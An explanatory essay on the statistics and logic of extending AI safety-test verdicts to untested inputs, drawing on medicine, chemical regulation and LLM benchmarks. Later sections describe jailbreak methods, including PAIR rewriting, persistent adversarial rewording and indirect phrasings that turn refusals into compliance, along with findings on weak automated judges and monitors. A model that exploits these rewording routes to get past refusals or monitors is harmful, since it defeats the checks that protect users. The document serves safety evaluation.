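# Inferring the safety of untested AI behaviours from similarity to tested ones

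## What is inferred, and on what evidence

In a safety evaluation, people run an AI system on a finite and usually small set of inputs and judge whether each output is safe. Once in use, the system receives inputs that nobody tried, and whoever decides on its release needs a reason to expect it to behave on them as it did in the test. The usual reason is that the new inputs resemble the tested ones, for which the outputs were judged safe. This inference can be sound or fail badly, depending on facts that an assessor can partly check.

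In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan points out that users keep finding prompts that evaluators never tried, and that real conditions probably vary too much for exhaustive testing. According to Chan, an assessor has to know both which conditions the system will meet and how its behaviour under them will differ from its behaviour in the test.

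### The terms, and an invented example

Suppose a company builds a medication-advice assistant on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to write replies to users. The testers choose 12 classes of drug (such as blood thinners and antidepressants) and 5 kinds of asker (patient, parent, carer, nurse and pharmacist). They write 10 differently worded questions for each of the 60 combinations, 600 in all. The assistant answers each question once, and none of the answers is harmful.

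A case is the unit of testing. In this example each case is a question, but a case could also be a task for an AI agent or a traffic scenario for a self-driving car. The verdict is the judgement of one case as safe or unsafe. The 600 questions are the tested set. The target range is the larger set of all cases for which the company wants its verdict to hold, perhaps every question about medicines that a member of the public might type.

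*New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that universe. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

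An assessor needs a stated rule, called a similarity measure, to judge how close an untested case is to a tested one. Untested cases that are close to a tested one are its neighbours. The rule may count shared attributes, such as drug class and the kind of person asking. For free text, researchers often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists, so the distance between two lists can be used to estimate how much the texts differ in meaning.

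Some untested cases lie between tested ones and others lie outside them. If the assistant answered safely about doses of 10 mg and 40 mg, inferring that it will also answer safely about 20 mg is interpolation, and inferring the same about 400 mg is extrapolation. A failure at 20 mg would have to fall between two doses that the assistant handled safely. For 400 mg, the closest evidence comes from 40 mg, and no higher dose was tested. The edge of the tested range is harder to find for text than for doses, because a question can have ordinary wording but quite a new subject.

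The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 listed drugs. Doctors check every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review the decisions after the renewals are sent, and then they review a sample of 5 to 10% each month. Because these stages are set by the number of patients rather than by drug, some of the 192 drugs are likely to come up once or never before the closest checking ends. Trust in the system on those drugs will then rest on its record with other drugs.

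### One safe answer to one prompt

The evidence is incomplete even for a question the testers asked, because the same prompt can produce different replies. An LLM normally draws each word or word fragment of its reply from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature 0, the system always takes the most probable word or fragment.

An assessor wants to know a prompt's failure probability, which is the chance that one response to it is unsafe when the model, the settings and the method of judging are fixed. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) defines the quantity this way. If the failure probability is p, then N responses in a row are all safe with probability (1 − p)^N. A prompt that fails once in a hundred tries will pass a single trial 99% of the time, and five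 trials in a row 95% of the time. Assessors have to estimate p from samples because in general nobody can compute it exactly. The number of possible replies is the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the reply's length, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. For each request, they compared one answer, built from the most probable tokens, with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B's single answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer among the 10,000. For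 Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

An automated judge labelled the answers, and with so many draws its rare mistakes could add up. But the Olmo result limits how much those mistakes can explain. If the judge had wrongly flagged even one in ten thousand of Olmo's safe answers, well over half of the requests would have counted as failures. A fairer reservation is that these models are small, and the rates may differ for larger ones.

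With fewer repetitions, the instability is smaller but still clear. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four open models 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that initialises random sampling). The response's label (refusal, partial help or full help) changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, it changed for 5 to 12%. Larsen attributes these remaining changes to noise in the judge and, probably, to rounding differences in the hardware.

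### The zero-failure bound

Six hundred safe answers do not prove that the risk is zero, but they do put a ceiling on it. Let p now stand for the chance of a harmful answer, averaged over the kind of question that the testers wrote, and let the n questions be independent draws. All n answers come out safe with probability (1 − p)^n, and the larger p is, the less likely that becomes. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

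(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

With n = 600 the bound is 0.5%. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for early clinical trials, gives 0.498%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would produce no harmful answers. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which splits the permitted error equally between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit would be 0.61% with a total permitted error of 5%, and 0.88% with the 1% they use in their own worked example.

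Establishing a low rate this way takes many trials. Showing that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is harmful takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even a rate of 0.5% matters for a busy service, because one that answers 10,000 questions a day could give up to 50 harmful answers.

The same formula works for parts of the test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes this use for groups of patients by age and gender. Parts are much weaker evidence than the whole:

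| Part of the invented test | Safe answers | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One question, asked once | 1 | 95% |
| One drug class with one kind of asker | 10 | 26% |
| One drug class | 50 | 5.8% |
| One kind of asker | 120 | 2.5% |
| The whole test | 600 | 0.5% |

As the top row shows, a single safe reply to a prompt rules out only a failure rate above 95%.

The bound of 0.5% concerns an average, so it fits both an assistant that fails once in 200 tries on every question and one that always fails on one question in 200 but never on the others. A test that asks each question once cannot distinguish them. NIST recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, and gives an example from ordinary reasoning tests. A group of LLMs averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether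 arguments are valid. The models answered the same question more consistently on the table problems than on the validity problems, but their scores varied more from one table problem to the next.

The questions also have to be drawn independently. Suppose the testers had written one question for each combination and then lightly reworded it nine times. The ten answers might then all pass or all fail together, and the test would be worth closer to 60 trials than 600. The bound for 60 trials is 4.9%. Broadwater (2026) similarly warns in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that when the same prompt is repeated, conditions on the server can make the answers correlated, and uncertainty estimates that assume independence may then be too optimistic.

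### Four premises

The bound covers new questions that arise in the same way as the old ones. Carrying the verdict over to a particular untested case takes a longer argument, which has four premises:

1. The verdicts on the tested cases are right.
2. The untested case is close to tested cases under a stated similarity measure.
3. Verdicts change little over that distance.
4. Nothing selects the untested cases for failure.

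In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to require developers to write down and defend such assumptions. Their paper is about tests for dangerous capabilities and lists different assumptions, but the same rule applies here. Nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests unless the assumptions can be justified.

When a test records no failures, it is easy to overlook whether its verdicts are right. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm whenever they claim a drug caused none. With LLMs, another model often does the checking for failures. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, one author scored 200 responses without seeing the automated labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 80% of the responses, and the automated judge caught 76% of those the human had marked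 as failures. If the judge in the medication test missed the same share of failures, the bound would rise from 0.5% to about 0.66%. The problem would be worse if the misses were concentrated in one drug class.

Human judges also disagree with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the Utah pilot. When a doctor asked for more information instead of agreeing, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases one or the other found the renewal appropriate. For a second company, Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests. Ordinary disagreement between doctors could make that threshold hard to reach even for a system that made no mistakes.

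### Three untested questions

The other premises come under strain in different places. Three questions that the medication test did not include show where.

A user of a tested kind asks about a tested drug class, but in an eleventh wording when only ten were tested. If the new wording comes from the same source as the other ten, the question falls among the tested cases, and the 0.5% bound applies on average to questions of its kind. If it comes from elsewhere, such as real users who misspell drug names and leave out their dose, the inference depends on similar wordings getting similar verdicts. That isn't safe to assume without testing, because Angell and colleagues found that even rewrites with no hostile intent can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

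Another user asks about a thirteenth class of drug. The question may match a tested one in every word except the drug's name, so an embedding may place the two close together even though a pharmacologist would consider them very different. Anyone making the inference must therefore say how they measure similarity, because two questions can be similar in one respect and not in another. Under a measure that takes drug class into account, this question is outside the tested range, so the 0.5% does not apply to it and its risk has to be estimated separately.

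The last user is trying to get harmful advice. This user's question may closely resemble a tested one, but the user can try one wording after another and keep whichever works. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63%. A failure rate that reassures a company about ordinary customers is therefore little reassurance about a persistent one. Utah's officials found a similar difference between typical and adversarial use. The status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions an outside red-teaming report (red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses) that identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, while the office's own review concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

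Automated driving and medicine are useful comparisons for LLMs because people in both fields have had to justify such inferences to regulators. A carmaker tests a finite number of traffic scenarios and must then argue that the car is safe on roads and in weather the tests never included. A drug company studies one group of patients, and a regulator has to decide what the results mean for another. Some of the tools are the same. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug-safety staff using the 3/n rule, under regulatory requirements, for side effects that no trial participant had. To argue that two cases are alike in the way that matters, people in both fields can also use knowledge from outside the test, such as the physics of braking or the biology of how a body handles a drug. Assessors of LLMs have much less of that knowledge and so far depend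 more heavily on experiments.

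## Stating the claim and choosing a measure of similarity

Before arguing from tested cases to untested ones, an assessor must decide what to claim about the target range and what makes two cases similar. These choices depend on each other, because a measure of similarity that adequately supports a modest claim may give no support to a stronger one.

### Three kinds of claim

The company with the medication assistant could claim that fewer than 0.5% of the answers are harmful, which is a claim about an average. It could instead claim that no question in the target range has a failure probability above 1%, which limits the risk in every case. Or it could claim that the assistant never does one particular thing, such as telling a patient who missed a dose to double the next one.

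Similar cases can support a claim about the average without supporting a limit on every case. For example, 1,000 questions about one drug might differ only in the dose, from 1 mg to 1,000 mg, and the assistant might give a harmful answer whenever it is asked about 125 mg, but at no other dose. Testers pick 100 doses at random and get 100 safe answers. If they predict that each untested dose will have the same result as the nearest tested dose, they will be right for 899 of the 900 untested doses. The average failure rate is 0.1%, well below the 3% upper bound given by 100 trials without a failure. But the limit on every case is false, and safe answers at 124 mg and 126 mg would not reveal the failure at 125 mg.

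To defend the limit, the assessor needs to know how fast the failure probability can change between neighbours. Suppose someone could show that it never changes by more than L per milligram. Then for an untested dose x and a tested dose t,

p(x) ≤ p(t) + L × |x − t|

If L were 0.1 percentage points per milligram, a dose 5 mg away from a tested one could be at most half a point riskier. In the example, the probability jumps from 0 to 100% within a single milligram, so L cannot be small. The formula also contains p(t), which is still almost unknown after one safe answer. To bring the upper bound on p(t) below 0.5% at each of the 100 tested doses, the testers would have to ask every question about 600 times, for a total of 60,000 answers.

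The claim that the assistant never recommends a double dose also covers every case, but it gives the assessor a specific behaviour to look for. The assessor can then ask what would have to be true for that behaviour to occur. Sometimes the answer is enough to rule a behaviour out. For example, an assistant with no connection to a pharmacy's ordering system cannot order an overdose, however a user words the request.

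Where there is no such barrier, it is harder to infer that a capability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart discuss tests in which evaluators give a model a proxy task and, if it fails, conclude that it cannot do a more complex, dangerous task. This inference assumes that success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task, so it fails if the model can do the dangerous task another way. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators with enough knowledge of the field might be able to justify this assumption for human misuse, but they see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own.

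### Five measures and where they go wrong

The simplest measure is a shared category. The assessor labels each case and counts two cases as close if their labels match. In the medication test, a label could combine a drug class and the type of person asking. Suppose one parent asks whether a ten-year-old with flu can have paracetamol, and another asks the same about aspirin. Both questions are labelled "painkiller, parent". But in children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, so "yes" is a safe answer to the first question and a harmful one to the second.

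Measuring similarity by shared wording requires no labels. One common measure divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "Can I take paracetamol with warfarin?" share five words out of seven, which gives 0.71. The score is high, but ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, a blood thinner, while paracetamol is the usual alternative. The measure can also give a low score to questions that mean nearly the same thing. "Is Nurofen OK on blood thinners?" scores 0 against the ibuprofen question, although Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen.

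Embeddings handle the Nurofen question better, because they reflect meaning as well as spelling. If u and v are the lists of numbers for two texts, the usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Texts on the same subject tend to score high, even when they differ in a way that matters for safety. For example, "Can I take 10 mg of methotrexate once a week?" describes a normal treatment for arthritis, but the same dose once a day can kill. The two questions share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. The embeddings also usually come from a different model than the assistant, so the distance between them may not match any difference in how the assistant processes the two questions.

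When numbers describe a case, the assessor can compare task parameters directly:

d(x, y) = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / sᵢ

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of parameter i (age, weight, dose) in the two cases, and sᵢ is the difference that the assessor counts as one step. Cases with nearly equal values are close. This measure fails at thresholds. Doctors do not give the diabetes drug metformin to patients whose kidney-function reading is below 30, so patients with readings of 31 and 29 count as close even though only the first may be given the drug. A parameter that the assessor left out, such as pregnancy, adds nothing to the distance.

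The last measure, shared cause, has no general formula. The assessor writes down what produces the outcome and counts two cases as close if the same process produces it in both. For example, simvastatin and pravastatin lower cholesterol by blocking the same enzyme, so what holds for one will often hold for the other. But grapefruit juice can raise simvastatin to risky levels and has little effect on pravastatin, because the body clears the two drugs by different routes. To predict the effect of grapefruit juice, the assessor would need to compare how the body clears the drugs rather than which enzyme they block.

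LLMs pose a further difficulty because whether an answer is safe depends on both which answer is correct and which answer the model gives. Pharmacology explains which answer is correct, but the answer the model gives depends on causes inside the model. The model can therefore treat two questions very differently even when they are alike to a pharmacologist.

### Goodman's objection

All five measures select some respects in which cases can be alike and ignore the rest. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that similarity means nothing without such a selection. Suppose a property is the set of things that have it. In a world of n things, any two things then share 2^(n−2) properties, because each shared property is a set made up of those two things and any subset of the other n − 2. By this count, two questions about ibuprofen share no more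 properties than a question about ibuprofen and a recipe for soup.

Goodman argues that counting only the important properties does not solve this problem, because which properties are important depends on who is comparing and why. He imagines three glasses: one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and one of water with a drop of red dye. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

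Goodman applies the same point to prediction. Many different curves pass through any set of points on a graph, so wherever the next point falls, it will lie on some curve with the earlier ones. The prediction that new cases will be like the old ones therefore rules out nothing until someone specifies how they will be alike. Once someone does, Goodman adds, the word "similar" is redundant. An assessor can accept this and replace "the new question is similar to a tested one" with "the new question concerns the same drug, dose and frequency", which is better for a safety report because a reader can check it.

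The assessor still needs a reason to pick those respects and not others, and knowledge of causes can supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes a condition that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966. In the known case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and there must be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection in the new case. In the example of the glasses, this condition rules out colour as a basis for the inference, because acid burns the throat through its chemistry, not its colour.

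Hesse's condition may be too strict, since some good analogies began without a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and suggested metal points would attract lightning too. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did.

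But both men used the analogy as a reason to run an experiment. An assessor who extends a safety verdict wants to use it to justify skipping one, which requires much stronger support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between showing that an idea deserves investigation and giving it a degree of probability. It also reports John Norton's view that no universal rule makes analogies work, and that each one depends on facts specific to its case. If Norton is right, assessors who have validated a similarity measure for one claim must validate it again for the next.

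### Read-across: similarity under regulation

Chemical regulators have a procedure for this kind of reasoning. Under the European Union's REACH regulation, companies that register a substance must supply data on its hazards, often from animal tests. To avoid a new test, they may use read-across, predicting a property of the untested "target" substance from tests on one or more "source" substances with a similar structure. Experts at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then judge whether the prediction is acceptable.

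ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) requires similar structure but never accepts it as enough. For example, sodium acetate is a common food additive, but replacing one of its hydrogen atoms with fluorine produces sodium fluoroacetate, a rat poison. The body converts the poison into a compound that stops cells from producing energy. Chemists call such a pair, in which a tiny change in structure causes a very large change in effect, an activity cliff. It is the chemical counterpart of the harmful answer at 125 mg, and a measure of structure alone cannot detect it.

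The company must therefore add a hypothesis that explains why the prediction should work and addresses both the similarities and the differences between the two structures. ECHA recognises two kinds of hypothesis. One is that the body turns both substances into the same compound, which alone causes the effect. The other is that the body is exposed to different compounds that act in the same way. The hypothesis must be specific to the property being predicted, because evidence that two substances irritate the skin equally does not show that they are equally likely to cause birth defects.

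ECHA's experts break each case into elements, such as the identity of the source substance and the quality of the source study, and score each element from 1 (not acceptable) to 5 (acceptable with high confidence). In general, every element needs at least a 3, so a company cannot make up for a weak explanation with an excellent laboratory study, as it could if the experts averaged the scores.

One element is bias. The experts ask how the company chose its source substance, which other candidates it considered, and whether those candidates' data would have changed the prediction. They also check whether the chosen study is the one that gives most cause for concern. An assessor of an LLM could cheat in the same way, by citing a similar prompt that passed and omitting an equally similar one that failed.

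ECHA allows a prediction that a substance has no harmful effect, but notes that there is typically no known mechanism to support such a prediction. A company can argue that the substance never reaches the part of the body it might damage, or that it does not interact harmfully with that part. Some direct evidence about the substance also strengthens the case, such as a smaller screening study when the company wants to predict the result of a full study of effects on unborn offspring. For LLMs, the equivalent would be to run a few trials in the untested area before relying on results from similar areas.

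Companies have used read-across more widely than regulators have accepted it. According to a background document for an ECHA workshop, the agency did not accept every case, and the framework came partly from efforts to understand why.

The choice of hypothesis can depend on specific biology. A 2025 report from the Nordic Council of Ministers applies the framework to isobutylparaben, which European authorities identified as a substance of very high concern. Data were missing on sperm quality in rats exposed around birth. Young rats break down the related substance butylparaben less well than their mothers do, so more of the unchanged molecule probably reaches them. The report therefore includes the hypothesis that different compounds have the same type of effect. Here similarity supported a finding of harm, so a mistake could restrict a harmless substance, whereas mistakenly inferring safety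 exposes people to a dangerous one.

### Shared categories in language models

Safety tests for LLMs usually sort their prompts by category, which makes it tempting to let a good score in one category stand for its neighbours. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, measured how far that would mislead. They ran 46 tests on 121 models and compared each model's scores across the categories within a test, 215 categories in all. Depending on the test, a category might be a subject, a programming language or a style of attack. For each group of tests they report the average gap between a model's best and worst category, on a scale of 0 to 100:

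| What the tests measure | Average gap between best and worst category |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (safety alignment) | 16.8 points |
| Answering harmless requests that look harmful (over-refusal) | 41.1 points |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 47.0 points |

Some of the 16.8-point gap is probably noise. One of the tests in that group has 550 prompts in 14 categories, or about 39 in each. A model with a 95% chance of passing any prompt would still show a gap of about 11 points by luck. Chance is a less likely explanation in WildGuard, a test with 754 harmful prompts in only five categories. On that test, the model listed as Grok 3 (actually Grok 3 mini) scored above 90 in two categories and below 70 in three. These weak categories are not visible in its average over all the safety-alignment tests, which was 94.0.

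The jailbreak results show the same problem on a larger scale. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 95 against a fixed set of manipulative prompts and 96 against requests written in ciphers and other encodings. It scored 20 against PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. All three tests are labelled "jailbreak robustness", but an assessor who inferred the third score from the first two would have greatly overestimated it.

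Deniz and colleagues conclude that safety training resembles overfitting, in that models learn to refuse familiar kinds of request without gaining a broader understanding of the risk. Their scores fit that explanation, but could also be explained by some categories containing harder prompts. In either case, an assessor cannot use a verdict on one category in place of a test of another, or conclude from a good average that every category is safe.

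The problem also arises outside safety. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well LLMs predict facts about individuals from other information in a dataset. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks on the same dataset, and expertise in the general subject did not explain the differences. The paper recommends validating a model separately for each task, because success at predicting some fields often did not carry over to others.

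### How well people guess what a model will get right

If labels are unreliable, an assessor might instead ask an experienced person which cases a model will handle alike, but the evidence on such guesses is discouraging. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), by Dreyfuss and Raux, reports that people also apply human ideas of difficulty to LLMs, where they do not hold. For example, a person who can do a hard sum can nearly always do an easy one, but this may not be true of an LLM.

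*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments. Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The changes they did make were regular enough for a small language model to predict which pairs would lead to one. The model's predictions also indicated that people react more to a wrong answer than to a right one.

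Vafa and colleagues used these predicted guesses to measure how well people's expectations fitted eight real LLMs. When mistaken trust and mistaken distrust counted as equally bad, the expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When mistaken trust counted as so much worse that a user should rely on the model only if 99% sure, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 out of 1 against 0.392 for the best model. That difference is too small to conclude much from, especially as it comes from simulated guesses about 500 sampled pairs. The level of the scores is more informative, because at this setting the score is close to the average chance of failure that people gave to questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.38 therefore means that they gave the model roughly a 60% chance of getting those questions right.

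In one example, two puzzles about football players who swap positions have almost identical wording and differ only in the starting positions. People who saw an unnamed LLM solve one became more confident that it would solve the other. When the researchers gave both puzzles to Llama-2 70B, it solved only the first. The models in the study are now several generations old, so it provides little evidence about which questions current models fail. It is better evidence of how people generalise, although its participants saw only one answer before they guessed. An assessor who has studied a model for weeks may do better, but should check that by recording predictions before running the tests.

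People's guesses also affect which cases a system has to handle, because users ask about what they think it is good at. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else, and its users soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Its users, seeing it succeed at the harder subject, trust it with all their mathematics, so it makes more mistakes in use than the weaker model.

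## Testing whether reworded requests get the same verdict

People ask for the same thing in different words, so any system in use will receive rewordings of the prompts its testers tried. Extending a verdict to these rewordings ought to be safest, because they are the closest prompts to the tested ones. When a parent asks how much paracetamol a six-year-old may have, the right answer is the same however the parent phrases the question. If rewording alone can turn a safe answer into a harmful one, the premise that similar prompts get similar verdicts fails even for the most similar prompts.

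### How the test works

The testers begin with seeds, which are prompts that the system has already handled safely. In the medication test, they could draw 60 of the 600 questions, one for each combination of drug class and asker. They then make perhaps ten variants of each seed, by hand or with a program that swaps words or paraphrases the prompt.

Someone has to check that each reworded request still asks for the same thing. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "I'm on warfarin, is ibuprofen OK?" ask the same thing. "Can I take ibuprofen now that I've stopped warfarin?" uses nearly the same words but may have a different answer. If the testers leave it in, they may count a correct reply as a failure.

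Testers then run the variants under the same settings as the seeds. A flip is a variant that gets an unsafe answer although its seed got a safe one. Most published tests use harmful requests, for which the safe answer is a refusal, so a flip in those tests means the model refused the seed but complied with the variant.

The seeds need repeated runs too, because even an unchanged prompt can get different replies. Suppose a model complies with a request 5% of the time, whatever the wording. If testers run the seed once, they will probably see a refusal. If they then try 25 variants, the chance that the model complies with at least one is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%. This would look like sensitivity to wording, but 25 repeats of the seed would have had the same chance of getting a compliant reply.

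Finally, people confirm the apparent flips by reading them, and the testers report two rates. The rate per variant estimates how often a rewording fails. The rate per seed is the share of original requests with at least one failing rewording. Twelve flips among 600 variants is a rate of 2% per variant, but those flips might come from 12 of the 60 seeds or from only two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting consistency across equivalent variants next to the benchmark score, because a model that refuses one phrasing may have learned to recognise the phrasing rather than the harm.

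### A test of two recent models

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) applied a procedure of this kind, which they call LEST, to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They started from the models' system cards, in which developers describe how a model behaves and how they tested it. They found 56 safety claims in the parts on self-harm, violence and bias, but only 29 could be tested by prompting. Most of the others concerned the model's internal workings or evaluations that an outsider cannot repeat.

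They then searched SORRY-Bench, a published set of 440 harmful requests, for prompts that could test the 29 claims. A prompt counted only if at least two of three researchers agreed that the model's response would be evidence about the claim, not just that the two shared a subject. The benchmark covered 17 of the 29 claims, so a developer could report a high score on it while 12 testable claims went untested.

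The rewording test used 97 seed requests from the same benchmark. A program changed words, added or removed adjectives and adverbs, paraphrased, or replaced one social group with another, often in several steps. Filters removed variants that were ungrammatical, too far from the seed in meaning or too close to it in wording, which left 1,836. Claude Opus 4.8 had refused 94 of the seeds and GPT-5.5 had refused 93. The two models gave 3,417 responses to variants whose seeds the same model had refused. Three automated judges voted on each response and found 312 apparent flips.

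When people checked these 312 cases, 19 held up:

| Stage of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| Apparent flips, according to the automated judges | 312 |
| Variant clearly kept the seed's harmful intent | 88 |
| Variant kept the intent, and the model really complied | 19 |

Confirmed flips make up 0.6% of the responses, compared with 9.1% under the judges' labels. They came from 11 of the 167 model-seed pairs (6.6%) and occurred in both models. So flips do occur in recent models, even under mild rewording, but relying on the automated count would have overstated their frequency sixteenfold.

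Even a confirmed flip can be disputed. In the paper's leading example, Claude Opus 4.8 refuses to list slurs that the user could use against one ethnic group. The variant names a different group and asks which slurs "will be used" against it, and the model lists them in the first run and all four reruns. Someone who wanted to recognise abuse might ask the variant question. The three annotators who judged the apparent flips agreed only moderately.

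Moshood and colleagues also compare the 19 flips with the claims in the system cards. Refusal was a suitable test for 11 of the claims, the seeds covered nine of those, and the flips contradicted six of the nine. This result depends on reading the claims broadly. For example, the slurs contradict a claim from a passage about a question-answering benchmark for bias, where the developer reported that the model's excessive caution "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs".

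The low flip rate applies only to the kinds of rewording that the program made. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared blunt and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, and two people who checked a sample found that nearly all kept their intent. The open model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. An assessor who reports that verdicts stay the same after rewording therefore has to specify which kinds of rewording were tested.

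### Why automated judges overcount flips

Part of the overcount comes from variants that no longer asked for anything harmful. In a sample of 150 variants, people found that 89% had kept the seed's intent, but only 28% of the apparent flips clearly had. If the sample is typical, variants whose intent had changed or become unclear produced an apparent flip about 60% of the time, and the rest about 3% of the time. A well-behaved model would show this pattern, because it should answer a request that has become harmless. Faulty variants are therefore much more common among the apparent flips than among variants in general, so checking a random sample of variants beforehand makes the flips look more reliable than they are.

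The judges also mistook some non-compliant responses for compliance. People examined the responses in the 135 cases where the variant kept, or might have kept, the original request's intent. They found real compliance in 19 cases and none in 94, and could not decide on the other 22.

A judge that did well on another test can do badly here, because the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right depends on how common harmful responses are. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 responses, and 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" labels were right. The judge missed 26 harmful responses and raised ten false alarms. These figures imply that roughly 195 of the responses were harmful and 75 were not, so the judge caught 87% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. At those rates, if the same judge labelled 1,000 responses of which six were harmful,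 about the confirmed rate in LEST, it would catch about five and raise some 130 false alarms, so only about 4% of its "unsafe" labels would be right.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches the harsher conclusion that four automated judges did little better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels on responses to adversarial prompts. However, another automated judge had already flagged every response, so the comparison leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result probably exaggerates how bad judges are in general. It is still relevant to a rewording test, because the apparent flips are also responses that a judge has flagged.

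Judges can also miss real flips. Two people relabelled 300 of the responses in Karne's study, and in most cases where their labels differed from the judge's, the judge had labelled the response evasive and they labelled it compliant. Moshood and colleagues had people check only the apparent flips, so nobody knows how many real ones the judges missed among the other 3,105 responses. If the judges missed one in 200, there would be about 16 more, nearly doubling the total. Having people also read a random sample of the unflagged responses would address this, but the sample would need to be large. By the zero-failure bound, finding no missed flips in 600 unflagged responses would still be compatible with a miss rate of 0.5%.

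### Flips gather on a minority of seeds

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on requests for ransomware notes, malicious code and similar material. The study is small, with 66 seed requests for one model and 65 for the other, but each seed had 25 variants and the responses were coded by hand. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the variants and GPT-4o 95.6%. Yet the verdict changed at least once across the variants for 31.8% of the seeds with GPT-4.1 and 27.7% with GPT-4o.

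Whether a third of the seeds is many or few depends on what one should expect from the rate per variant. Let f be the share of variants that flip. If flips were independent and equally likely for every seed, the share of seeds with at least one flip in k variants would be

1 − (1 − f)^k

If flips fell at random across variants, 74% of seeds would have at least one flip for GPT-4.1 (f = 5.28%, k = 25) and 67% would for GPT-4o (f = 4.37%). The observed shares are less than half of that, so the flips must be concentrated on a minority of seeds. For GPT-4.1, 87 flips fell on 21 seeds, about four each. Variants of those 21 seeds flipped 17% of the time on average, and the other 45 seeds had no flips.

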